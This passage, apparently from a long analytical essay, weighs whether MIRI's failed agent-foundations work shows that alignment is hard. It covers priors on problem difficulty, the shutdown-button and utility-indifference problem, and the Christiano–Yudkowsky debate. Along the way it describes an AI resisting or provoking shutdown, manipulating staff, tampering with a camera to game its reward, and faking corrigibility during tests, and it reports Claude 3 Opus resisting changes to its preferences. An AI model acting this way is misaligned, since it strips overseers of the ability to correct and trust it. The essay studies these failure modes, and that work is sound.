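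Soares's three possible causes for MIRI's setback (poor execution, a difficult domain, a flawed theory) compete in the same way, and it is hard to choose among them after only one attempt. Choosing is easier when the attempt can be repeated. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) is about coding agents, which are AI systems that fix faults in software. When an agent fails, the fault may be hard to fix, the underlying model may be too weak, or the run may have gone wrong. If the same model fixes the same fault on another try, the failure was due to a bad run. Repeated runs showed that bad runs are common.

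Without repetition, the causes are much harder to separate. The same researchers examined automatic alarms that predict when a run will fail. Differences between software faults accounted for 64% to 82% of the variation in the alarms' scores, and differences between runs on the same fault accounted for the rest. The scores carried no measurable information beyond how hard the fault was and which model was working on it, so an alarm could not show whether a retry would help. Outside observers of a research programme are in a worse position, because they see only one run, usually incomplete, and no one will restart MIRI's 2017 programme from the beginning to see whether it goes better.

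### How much should fruitless years count?

Dividing problems into "tractable" and "hard" is crude. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, treats difficulty as a quantity in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, a problem is solved completely once the work put into it reaches a threshold, and not at all before. Nobody knows where the threshold is, and for some problems, such as economical fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, people don't know it even to within a factor of ten.

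For such cases, he suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold increase in work has the same chance of containing the threshold. If success could plausibly take as little work as x or as much as y, the chance of having succeeded after z work is log(z/x)/log(y/x).

Suppose solving alignment takes between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each of the six factors of ten in that range has a sixth of the probability. If 100 researcher-years of work don't solve it, that rules out the first two factors of ten, which held a third of the probability. Each of the remaining four then has a quarter, and the median estimate rises from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000.

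This is a substantial change, but it leaves a good deal of hope. Another 1,000 researcher-years, which a field of 500 people would complete in two years, would bring the total to 1,100 and has a 26% chance of reaching the threshold. Before any work began, the chance of reaching it within 1,100 researcher-years was 51%. One more year by a single researcher has only about a one in 900 chance. A framework at this point can therefore look nearly hopeless when judged by what a small team can add, even though a large field would still have a substantial chance of success.

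Cotton-Barratt's range has an upper end, so it assumes that enough work will solve the problem. One can set aside some probability for the case where no amount of work would. If that probability starts at 20%, it rises to 27% after a hundred years without success. He also discusses a related prior, the Pareto distribution, for people who know nothing about the scale of a problem. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed it for the difficulty of building general AI. It has no upper end, and after z units of work, the chance that one more unit brings success is α/z, where one has to estimate α from other problems. Under both priors, the value of an extra year is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done.

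The important assumption in the cross-framework inference is that all the work counts toward one total. If a hundred years of agent foundations research count as a hundred years spent on alignment, prosaic researchers should update on that failure in full. If agent foundations has its own threshold, unrelated to theirs, they shouldn't update at all. Between these extremes, because the scale is logarithmic, discounting the work by a factor of ten only halves the update. If one year in ten was relevant to the prosaic researchers' problem, they should count ten years of failure instead of a hundred, which still rules out a sixth of the probability. If only one year in a hundred was relevant, the update disappears.

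The method is meant for people who know little beyond the fact that no one has succeeded yet. Researchers in a field usually know more. They may see clearly that a solution isn't close, or they may have part of one. Cotton-Barratt warns that partial progress is hard to interpret, because a single sub-question can contain almost all the difficulty. Logical induction solved a problem that MIRI had set itself, but on this model we can't tell whether that was a third or a thousandth of the way to a theory of alignment.

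### The no alternatives argument

Some people favour prosaic alignment because nothing else seems to be left. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of reasoning in physics, where string theory has many supporters although no experiment can yet test it. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger ask whether scientists may trust a theory more because they have searched hard for an alternative and found none. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s on. They strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find something like it, but didn't have much trust in any particular version.

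The theory makes no prediction about what physicists will think of, so a failed search for alternatives isn't ordinary evidence about it. Dawid and his co-authors connect the two through the number of alternatives that exist. If there are few, a search is more likely to come up empty, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be the right one. Given these two assumptions and some weaker ones, they prove that a failed search raises the probability of the theory. The proof works even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain.

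The theorem gives only the direction of the change. A search can also fail because the problem is too difficult for the people working on it, and Dawid and colleagues include this in their model as a separate cause. This is another case of explaining away, because the difficulty of the problem could account for the failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are equally likely to be many alternatives or none, and that the theory has a 20% chance of being right if there are many and a 60% chance if there are none, or 40% overall. The problem is equally likely to be easy or too hard for current science. If alternatives exist and the problem is easy, the search has a 50% chance of finding one. In every other case it finds nothing. A failed search then raises the theory's probability from 40% to 43%, but it raises the probability that the problem is too hard by more, from 50% to 57%.

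In a summary for general readers, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the No Alternatives Argument may give a theory substantial or tiny support, depending on the context. Menon's main criticism, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018), is that an argument that can't guarantee more than negligible support is no use for defending an untested theory. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors that make the support significant are plausible in a successful research field. That may help physicists, who have a long record of theories that later passed their tests. Alignment researchers can't make the same reply, because no framework has yet aligned a system much more capable than its makers, so they have no comparable record.

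The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's difficulty. That would be an odd assumption about alignment, where a hard problem may simply be one with few solutions, but it matters little because Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem without it.

Philippe van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* raises a more basic objection. He asks why the number of rival theories should affect the probability of the one scientists have. It would if they chose theories at random, but they hold a theory because they have reasons to think it true. He concludes that the proof will persuade only people who already accept that something other than empirical evidence can support a theory.

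He adds a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background belief. Eliminating one of those five makes the background belief less likely, and he argues that the other four should then become less likely too, even though they have one fewer rival. This is less convincing because it counts the elimination twice. Ordinary updating already lowers the probability of the background belief and raises all nine remaining hypotheses from 10% to about 11%, but he then treats the lowered belief as a second piece of evidence. He is right, though, that "there are now fewer alternatives" is too vague to fix a probability, because it can matter which alternative was eliminated.

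The assumption he attacks is also the one that applies least well to alignment. Physical theories that make different predictions can't all be right, so having fewer rivals makes the remaining one more likely, but several alignment frameworks can succeed together. If agent foundations, interpretability and prosaic methods would all work on an easy problem and all struggle on a hard one, then having few workable alternatives to prosaic alignment probably means that prosaic alignment will struggle too. A failed search for alternatives would then lower its odds.

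## How strong a test was MIRI's attempt?

Paul Christiano thinks MIRI's attempt was a weak test. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. He wrote that Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is difficult seemed to come largely from having worked on it. Christiano objected that society has put very little total effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He added that it may well be very hard, and that people may fail to solve it even if it is easy.

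### The comparison with other fields

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with other fields. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a group like MIRI would fail at 90% of the problems those fields routinely solve. Its attempt at alignment would then be weak in the two-world model's sense, and its failure would raise the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to at most 53%.

Christiano stated the comparison without arguing for it. It is plausible for most of science, since a few dozen people in Berkeley would not have developed a vaccine or a new kind of chip. But much of MIRI's work was mathematics, where small groups often do well, and MIRI sometimes did. A logic professor told Richard Ngo that a 2013 result on truth in probabilistic logic, which Christiano and Yudkowsky published with two others, belongs in every logic textbook. So MIRI's failure to find a piece of mathematics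 counts for more than its failure at an average research problem would.

Christiano's list includes another reason for caution. He wrote that researchers in other fields choose problems that look tractable or just out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it is important, and nobody made sure it was soluble. Other fields' record of solving problems is therefore too optimistic a guide to alignment. This is a reason to start with a higher probability that alignment is hard, but it doesn't make MIRI's failure stronger evidence.

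Christiano also thought Yudkowsky moved too quickly from "this technique doesn't solve the problem now" to "research on this technique won't help". Future researchers can choose the details of a technique, so an argument that research on it won't help has to cover the versions they will think of later as well as the current one.

### Researchers and years

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, uses an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, "if we're counting generously", compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. At the time, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team. Even 300 may overstate the field's effort, because Christiano thought relatively few researchers were working effectively on the technical problems most relevant to existential risk.

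The 2025 survey's estimate of more than 500 full-time staff covers only people who adjust models by optimising their output, not the whole field, so the two figures don't give a growth rate.

MIRI's research effort was small compared with that of the machine learning field. Its highest annual spending between 2019 and 2024 was $7.7 million, enough for about 31 people, assuming each employee cost $250,000 a year. If all of them had worked on the 2017 programme for three years, they would have put in 93 researcher-years. The true number must be lower because MIRI also had other research and other staff. A machine learning field of 100,000 people, each working 250 days a year, does 400 researcher-years of work in a day.

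Ngo, who now works on agent foundations himself, blames funders for keeping MIRI small. By his account, the foundation Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, for $500,000. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, who worked at the foundation, argued in 2017 that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many new people to the field. Ngo objects that most of those researchers didn't yet take the risk seriously. More money might not have produced results, but it is hard to argue that this framework was fully tested.

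Whether 93 researcher-years is too few to learn from depends on the least work that could have solved the problem. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic prior, a hundred researcher-years without success rule out a third of the probability if the problem could take anywhere from one researcher-year to a million, but none of it if the problem would take at least a thousand. Christiano's comparison is in effect a claim that few serious research problems can be solved with so little work. That seems right for making a powerful AI system safe, but less clearly right for finding a neat mathematical definition, which one or two people sometimes manage in a few years. MIRI's attempt was therefore a better test of whether certain definitions were easy to find than of whether alignment is possible.

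### The formula for corrigibility

Christiano's own example, a "coherent formula for corrigibility", is a definition of this kind. He wrote that MIRI's failure to find one is not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out the problem in *Corrigibility*, a paper they circulated in 2014 and published in 2015. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts MIRI's attempt. In the simplest version, an AI has two utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes). One rewards its normal work and the other rewards a clean shutdown, and a button is supposed to switch the AI from the first to the second. While the AI follows the first, a press would lower its expected score, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it can edit its own code, it also has a reason to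 delete the part that responds to the button.

An obvious fix is to merge the rules into one that scores the AI on its work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. The AI will then keep the code, because shutting down after a press earns points, but it will still care whether anyone presses the button.

Suppose the AI runs a warehouse. Half its days go well and score 100, and half go badly and score 20, so it expects an average of 60. If a clean shutdown scores 90, the AI does better when someone presses the shutdown button, so it has a reason to alarm the staff until they do. If a clean shutdown scores 10, it has a reason to hide the button.

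Utility indifference removes both incentives by adding a correction term to the shutdown score. If shutdown is worth 90 and the alternative is worth 60, a correction of −30 makes them equal, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the staff.

This works until something changes. If the morning delivery fails to arrive, the AI will expect only 20 from carrying on but still 60 from a button press, so it will try to get itself shut down.

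The designers could keep the correction up to date, so that a press always gives the AI the score it expects if nobody presses. Let p be the probability of a press under some plan, and N the expected work score in the cases where nobody presses. The plan is worth pN + (1 − p)N, which equals N. The probability p drops out, as the designers wanted, but the AI now evaluates every plan as if nobody could press the button. It can also raise N by influencing which days end in a press. If it terrifies the staff into pressing on every bad day, the only days without a press are good ones, and the value of its plan rises from 60 to 100.

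Another fix is to give the AI, after a press, the points it would have scored from then on if the button had jammed. On a bad day this is 20, so the AI no longer gains by frightening the staff. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it builds a helper robot and can gain one point by leaving out the shutdown button, it will. EA Crux Project's *Corrigibility Failure*, an unsigned wiki page, says utility indifference proved insufficient because the AI won't preserve the safety apparatus.

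MIRI held workshops on the problem with various kinds of mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies concedes that the world has not tried nearly as hard on corrigibility as on string theory, and that nobody offered the seven-figure salaries that AI companies pay for work on capabilities. MIRI's side therefore accepts Christiano's premise about effort but disagrees with him about what MIRI learned from the attempt.

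The search also mattered to people who train neural networks. Someone who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 will struggle to write training examples for addition, or to test whether a system has learned it. MIRI hoped a precise account of a correctable mind would at least give developers a target to train towards.

### What later researchers tried

Elliott Thornley (2024), a philosopher then at Oxford, defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He considers it an engineering problem that decision theorists can help with. His theorems show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents, which care more about the distant future,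 will give up more to control the button.

The theorems generalise MIRI's difficulty beyond particular failed formulas and show a designer which conditions to consider dropping. Thornley proposes to drop completeness, the assumption that an agent faced with two outcomes always either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A person torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician may have no preference, and an extra £10 a year for the lawyer won't settle it. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra £10 would make them prefer law. Thornley wants agents that lack a preference in this sense between being shut down sooner and later. A setback at the warehouse would then not make such an agent favour having the button pressed, because it was not exactly indifferent to begin with.

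One reader suspected that Thornley's proposal departs less from standard utility theory than he believes, and that describing the outcomes more fully would bring his agents back within it. The reply was that the practical concern is whether anyone can train agents to have these preferences. It may be hard to train an agent to spend resources on its goals except when doing so would mean resisting shutdown. Thornley's specification is promising, but developers would still need a reliable way to meet it.

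Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that other approaches tend to treat corrigibility as a constraint on some further goal, such as making the world good, and that this further goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Harms would leave out even harmlessness and moral values, and would reward a model for things like surrendering power. He hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers find its remaining flaws, so that each round of repairs would bring it closer to full corrigibility.

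This is a reason to try the approach, but it doesn't prove that the approach works. When a reader claimed that Harms had reduced corrigibility to engineering, Harms called the description too reductive. He thinks developers might manage without a major theoretical breakthrough, provided that he is broadly right, the pull towards corrigibility is stronger in practice than the pull away from it, and he hasn't missed any big complications. He said he wouldn't bet his career on all of that, "much less the world". A critic added that an AI with some other goal would behave like a corrigible one during testing in order to pass, and that current training can't distinguish between the two. Harms replied to such worries that there are theoretical arguments in both directions and that people will basically have to find out by testing, though he would much prefer that nobody build superintelligence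 yet.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has gone furthest towards a proof. His agent has five separate scores in strict order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, honesty, limited side effects and success at its task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher score. The AI in the warehouse would therefore install the button on its helper robot, because a working switch outranks the point it could save. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers exactly in a simple off-switch game. He also proves a limit on the probability of a violation over many steps, even if the agent creates other agents. This second proof assumes that developers have learned each score with only small errors and that the agent plans nearly optimally.

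These assumptions include much of what worries MIRI, because someone has to find a score that really measures deference and then get the system to pursue it. A critic raised a similar point about a 2019 construction, which seemed to work only in a known environment and only if the designer already understood the agent's concepts and could pick out "someone pressed the button" in its model of the world. Developers of large neural networks train the network and then try to find out what it has learned to pursue, rather than writing a utility function and installing it.

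### Does the later work support Christiano or MIRI?

MIRI is pessimistic about corrigibility partly because it considers the idea very hard to describe cleanly. It also claims that training won't produce corrigibility in a very capable system anyway, because being open to correction conflicts with being good at reaching goals.

The later work weakens the first claim. In about a decade, a handful of people came up with ideas that the workshops had not, and one of those ideas is backed by proofs for a simplified setting. This is roughly what we would expect if MIRI's search was too small to settle the matter. The second claim is about as strong as it was. Thornley's theorems lend it some support, since they show that ordinary-looking agents tend to interfere with the button. And none of the three proposals has been demonstrated in a system much more capable than its makers.

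So Christiano was right that MIRI's failed search was not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He had not claimed to know whether it is workable, and that question remains open.

Christiano and Yudkowsky may also have meant different things by "corrigibility". *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representatives of opposite camps, "Prosers" and "Poets". In an earlier discussion, one participant concluded that Christiano meant a system with certain helpful behaviours, such as learning what its users want and accepting their corrections. MIRI was looking for an account of a mind that would remain correctable even while rewriting its own code. If that reading is right, MIRI's failure is even weaker evidence about the kind of corrigibility that Christiano hopes to train.

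### When a failed attempt produces an insight

Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and tries to cover the rest with 31 dominoes. If they fail after an afternoon, they have learned little, because there are a great many possible arrangements. But if they notice that every domino covers one black square and one white square, and that the missing corners were the same colour, they know that no arrangement will work, however long they spent trying.

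MIRI's defenders believe that work on corrigibility produced an insight of this sort. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that reprints parts of the supplement, recalls that a sentence in an earlier draft gave the technical intuitions from this work as the real reason MIRI is so confident that the problem is hard. The post says the sentence should have been in the book.

MIRI's central intuition is that the same kind of thinking solves technical problems and defeats safeguards. A capable system is good at getting around obstacles, and if its goals differ even slightly from its developers', their attempts to correct it are obstacles. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason. Its researchers also expect the difficulties in the simple models to reappear in real systems, and they don't expect the extra complications to make anything easier.

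This is a fair reply to the objection that MIRI's effort was small, because an argument can be good however few people worked on it. But anyone can check the domino argument in a minute, without knowing how long its discoverer spent trying to cover the board. If MIRI's argument is equally clear, readers should judge it directly and disregard the failed search. If some of MIRI's confidence rests on reasons it can't put into an argument, readers need another way to check it.

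Christiano suggested two. Mathematicians with conflicting intuitions about a theorem can settle the matter by proof, and intuitions that come from experience of the world should lead to better predictions. He offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would favour him. Yudkowsky and Soares claim one successful prediction. In a 2024 experiment, the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and they say that informed people had expected such behaviour since the 2000s. A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that follow-up work, which looked at why some models do not behave this way, did not support the forecast. Neither result settles what a far more capable system would do, so the claimed success is weak support for such strong confidence.

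The post's author accepts that readers may reasonably doubt MIRI at this point, but thinks they can still conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless. That conclusion only requires alignment to be quite difficult.

### Slow progress before a deadline

Even if MIRI's failure is no evidence about how hard alignment is, there may be good reason to worry about the field's pace. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with past engineering projects by the person-years they took. Its author places alignment above the steam engine and probably below the Apollo programme, and guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the work. On this view the problem is soluble, but the author doesn't think the field is on track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

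Suppose the first 15% of the work took ten years. At the same pace, the other 85% would take about 57 more. A field six times as large could finish that in under ten years, but only if people can divide the work among themselves, and theoretical work often has to be done one step at a time.

Running out of time is not evidence that the problem is insoluble, and another framework risks running out of time only if it is slow too. Christiano can accept both points, since he thinks people could easily run out of time on an easy problem.

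### Is there a theory to find?

MIRI may have failed because intelligence is too messy to have a simple theory. In a retrospective of the field, Ngo praised agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. A reader objected in 2026 that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The reader thought that any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that even a closer study of human intelligence would be more relevant.

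The reply was a list of precedents. Before Newton, motion looked too complicated for a law as short as F = ma. The variety of living things looked too complicated for a simple explanation before Darwin, and so did mathematical thought before Turing. While nobody understands a subject, it is hard to tell whether it is really messy or only looks that way, and in many fields it was a mistake to assume the mess was real.

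These examples show that a subject looking messy is weak evidence against there being a theory of it, but they don't make a theory of intelligence likely, because a list of great discoveries leaves out the subjects where nobody made one. For example, nobody has found a law as simple as F = ma for recessions. The reply acknowledged that the pattern doesn't hold in all fields.

Another participant said that people have not seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence. Apart from MIRI and various academics, hardly anyone has come close, and their work is tiny compared with the effort put into improving deep learning. If so, MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether a theory exists, because a small group would probably have failed either way.

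"Hardly anyone" may be too strong for theories of learning. Rif Saurous, a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, recalled in a comment to Ngo that the learning theorists and neuroscientists in his laboratory believed Vladimir Vapnik's mathematical theory of learning largely explained how brains generalise from examples. They thought the key was to limit how complicated a pattern the learner could fit. They more or less dismissed neural networks, partly because other methods had better theory and were easier to train. Later, very large networks turned out to generalise well even when they could memorise all their training data. So capable people did search for a theory of learning, but the one they settled on led them away from the approach that later worked. They were not looking for a theory of goals or agency, though, and that kind of theory may indeed have received very little attention.

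MIRI may also have started too early. One reader pointed out that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics, and that engines gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. On both accounts, the theory developed alongside working machines, which MIRI mostly lacked in 2014. But theory has sometimes come first. *Agent foundations*, an essay defending the field, gives the example of Turing, who worked out what computation is before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

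One early contributor to agent foundations doubted that the work has much to do with the AI systems people are now developing. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and said he strongly disliked overselling it. If he is right, even complete success at MIRI would have done little to align today's models, so its failure is weak evidence that nobody can align them.

### Other kinds of agent foundations

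One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the research MIRI used to fund probably won't produce many useful results, but refused to extend this to all of agent foundations. The commenter was optimistic about four lines of work:

- natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts
- singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what neural networks learn
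- computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to keep track of in order to predict its observations
- incomplete preferences, the idea behind Thornley's proposal

To the commenter's knowledge, only natural abstractions had been on Yudkowsky's or Soares's radar.

The other person in this exchange argued that MIRI has money in reserve and chooses not to spend it on such research, and that its leaders are experienced enough for this choice to count as evidence. It should count for something, but if the leaders had not looked closely at three of the four lines, it is mostly evidence about the research they knew. The commenter also asked for an argument about the research itself rather than an appeal to MIRI's judgment.

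People disagree about what counts as agent foundations. In the 2026 discussion, Ngo included work on games between several agents and on using causal graphs to define an agent, but he was inclined to credit singular learning theory and computational mechanics to mainstream learning theory. A wider boundary means that MIRI tested a smaller part of the framework. Incomplete preferences are the best example for the commenter's view, because they address the problem MIRI's workshops failed to solve, and a philosopher outside the institute proposed using them.

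## Which premises carry the step from one framework to all of them?

If MIRI's attempt was a weak test, its failure can't take anyone very far towards the view that every framework will fail. Yudkowsky has another argument for that view. He set most of it out in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons to which Christiano was responding, and MIRI now publishes it in a revised version. In the same year, Soares surveyed other people's research plans and argued that most of them miss the hard part. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

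1. Every framework has to produce a system that keeps pursuing the intended goal even when it is far more capable than anything its developers could safely test.
2. By default it won't, because capabilities generalise further than alignment does. That is, they carry over better to situations unlike those in training.
3. Current plans do not address this difficulty.
4. People get only one attempt with the first system capable of killing everyone, because a failure kills everyone.
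5. Somebody will build such a system before researchers have a plan that addresses the difficulty.
6. Therefore every current framework will very probably fail.

Yudkowsky's argument does not use MIRI's slow progress as a premise, and it does not conclude that alignment is impossible. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low standard for success and would settle for a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

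### A difficulty that every framework shares

Yudkowsky thinks the shared difficulty is the gap he described in the 2021 chat between the tasks on which developers can safely train a system and the dangerous tasks it has to handle later. He thinks a similar gap exists outside machine learning, because nobody would work on a live, unaligned superintelligence to align it. An agent foundations researcher with a finished formula would face this gap, as would a prosaic researcher with a well-behaved model.

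A framework could avoid the gap by aiming only at weak systems. Yudkowsky answers that a sponge is safe too, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. In his view, an aligned system has to be powerful enough to prevent this by doing something drastic. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses it only to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it.

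Christiano rejects this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities an unaligned system would need to grow explosively. If he is right, a framework that works only for moderately capable systems could still be very valuable.

Even if every framework has to cross the gap, some may be much more likely to succeed than others. Every new aircraft has to make a first flight, but a designer who has tested a model in a wind tunnel has better odds than one who has only a sketch. Yudkowsky himself describes two routes to alignment and considers them unworkable for different reasons. One is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and then let it act without correction. He thinks human values are too complicated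 for anyone to get this right the first time. The other is to build a corrigible system, but he thinks accepting correction conflicts with pursuing goals. MIRI's failed search for a formula concerned only corrigibility. Vanessa Kosoy, an agent foundations researcher whom MIRI has supported, is also pessimistic about formalising corrigibility, but she thinks having a system learn what people value is more promising.

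### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs much more reliably than wrong goals. Suppose a delivery robot believes it can roll down stairs. It falls, earns no reward, and training corrects the belief. But suppose its goal is to make the doorbell camera show a parcel, when its makers wanted it to deliver one. As long as delivering a parcel is the only way to make the camera show one, the robot loses no reward, so training doesn't correct the goal. The two goals lead to different behavior once the robot is clever enough to tamper with the camera.

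Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes. The abilities it produced carried over to new surroundings, even to the Moon, but people didn't adopt passing on genes as their goal, and many use contraception. He also believes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training tends to find, and that alignment has no such core. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's capabilities increase rapidly and its alignment fails to keep up.

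Soares considers an objection that he attributes, perhaps imperfectly, to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The objection is that a system learns from every training step both how to get things done and what to get done, so with the right reward the two should improve together. Soares replies that many of the system's gains will not come from training steps. Much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. An AI could likewise pick up abilities by working things out for itself, and nothing in that process would teach it what its developers want.

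Christiano thinks evolution is a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and that animal breeding is a closer one. He expects that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would probably have those traits across the present range of human abilities, although the process might plausibly break down far beyond it. He also thinks developers don't need to make one great leap from weak systems to strong ones, since they can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. A 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that developers only have to get safely from one model to the next. Kosoy finds the breeding example less reassuring, because the people might learn to game the breeders' tests, and because friendly humans already exist, whereas aligned superhuman AI does not.

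Another critic pointed out that children stay fond of animals after learning that animals are made of cells. So at least one kind of general intelligence keeps caring about the same things when its understanding of the world changes. The reply was that developers need more than this, because they have to choose what the system cares about.

Evolution is a single case, and nobody was directing it. The argument about feedback is stronger because it would hold even if humans had never evolved. It shows that good behaviour in training doesn't determine a system's goal, but not that the goal will be bad. Christiano accepts much of this argument, agreeing that a system will learn how the world works more robustly than it learns to be nice, and that beyond some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether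 people can notice a wrong goal and correct it while capabilities are still rising.

### Two plans that Soares thinks miss the problem

Soares wrote most of his survey as imaginary dialogues with researchers. He had not shown the text to most of them and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of their proposals. He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would keep a system aimed at the intended goal through the sharp left turn.

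One of the plans Soares discussed, in a dialogue with an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt, was Truthful AI. Developers would train AI systems to be truthful, and could then ask a system whether it was planning to deceive them and how to fix that. Soares compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is an easier task because diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Even so, he thinks nobody knows how to make a system keep pursuing diamond after its capabilities take off. It might instead pursue something that only resembled diamond in training.

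Truth is a harder target because whether an answer is truthful depends partly on what the listener will understand by it, how the AI translates its own concepts into human ones, and what it can honestly leave out. Anyone who could build a reliably truthful superintelligence would therefore already know how to solve the original problem of aiming a system at a chosen goal.

The real Cotton-Barratt replied that Truthful AI had never been an attempt at the hard part. He hoped it would help society deal with alignment and attract talented people whose work might later overlap with the hard part. He said he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that attacking it too early would produce work that missed the point. So Soares was right that the plan leaves out the hard part, but Truthful AI had not claimed to address it.

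The other plan grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed by Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Developers train an AI alongside a reporter, a second system that describes what the AI knows, including whether the AI has begun to consider deception. A third system uses these reports to bring out bad behaviour, so that training can correct it.

Soares raises two problems. If the AI's new abilities didn't come from gradient descent, further gradient descent may not correct the behaviour quickly enough. The AI may also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He imagines scientists who scan animal brains throughout evolution and have mostly decoded the visual cortex by the time primates appear. Then one species invents language and starts thinking about topology, and the tools that worked on vision are little help in understanding those thoughts.

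If the reporter does keep up, it probably has to be very capable itself and go through its own sharp left turn. Developers then need some way to keep the reporter honest, which brings them back to Truthful AI. This objection is good, but it is weaker if a reporter can use the AI's own machinery for understanding its concepts instead of building its own. Soares's imaginary opponent hopes for something similar, because any process able to find an intelligent system should, in the opponent's view, also be able to find its decoder.

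Christiano's evidence is that ARC's report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that about half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's. Researchers who list a difficulty and work on it aren't avoiding it, even if they fail to solve it.

Soares counts nine or more approaches that assume away the key problems or try to get around them, and about three, all with MIRI's support, that attack some part of the hard problem. He thinks natural abstractions research could help if it succeeded wildly, and perhaps ambitious interpretability could too. Two others might make systems slightly safer. The count isn't independent of MIRI's opinion, because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, most of the people he thinks are doing original work that would help.

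The survey is also incomplete. One reader complained that it left out the reader's own agent design. The reader offered a proof that, at a high enough setting, this agent would not try to kill everyone and would eventually be at least as intelligent as a human. The reader admitted that the proof assumes the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, and that nobody could run the agent in its current form.

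### What future researchers might think of

Even a complete survey would cover only the plans that exist. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky treats future inventions unevenly, readily allowing that a future AI may find an unforeseen way round a safeguard but giving future researchers much less credit for finding a better safeguard.

Kosoy answers with an argument that she credits to Yudkowsky. Something important that a rocket's designers overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. When people aim at a narrow target, surprises tend to hurt them. This is a fair reason to distrust an untested design, but it applies less well to research, where people can keep the few ideas that turn out well and discard the rest, provided they survive the bad ones.

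Soares is more hopeful about future research than the argument's conclusion suggests. He guessed that at the last decade's pace, the theoretical work he favours would take a century to explain minds well enough to align them. But only three to six people were doing that work, and he thought that with fifty, one of them might make a discovery that opens up the rest of the problem. He called the problem "normally hard" and predicted "death by problem not assailed". This is a reason to recruit people to work on the hard part, and it suggests that current plans fail more because of where researchers have chosen to work than because of the nature of alignment.

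### One decisive attempt

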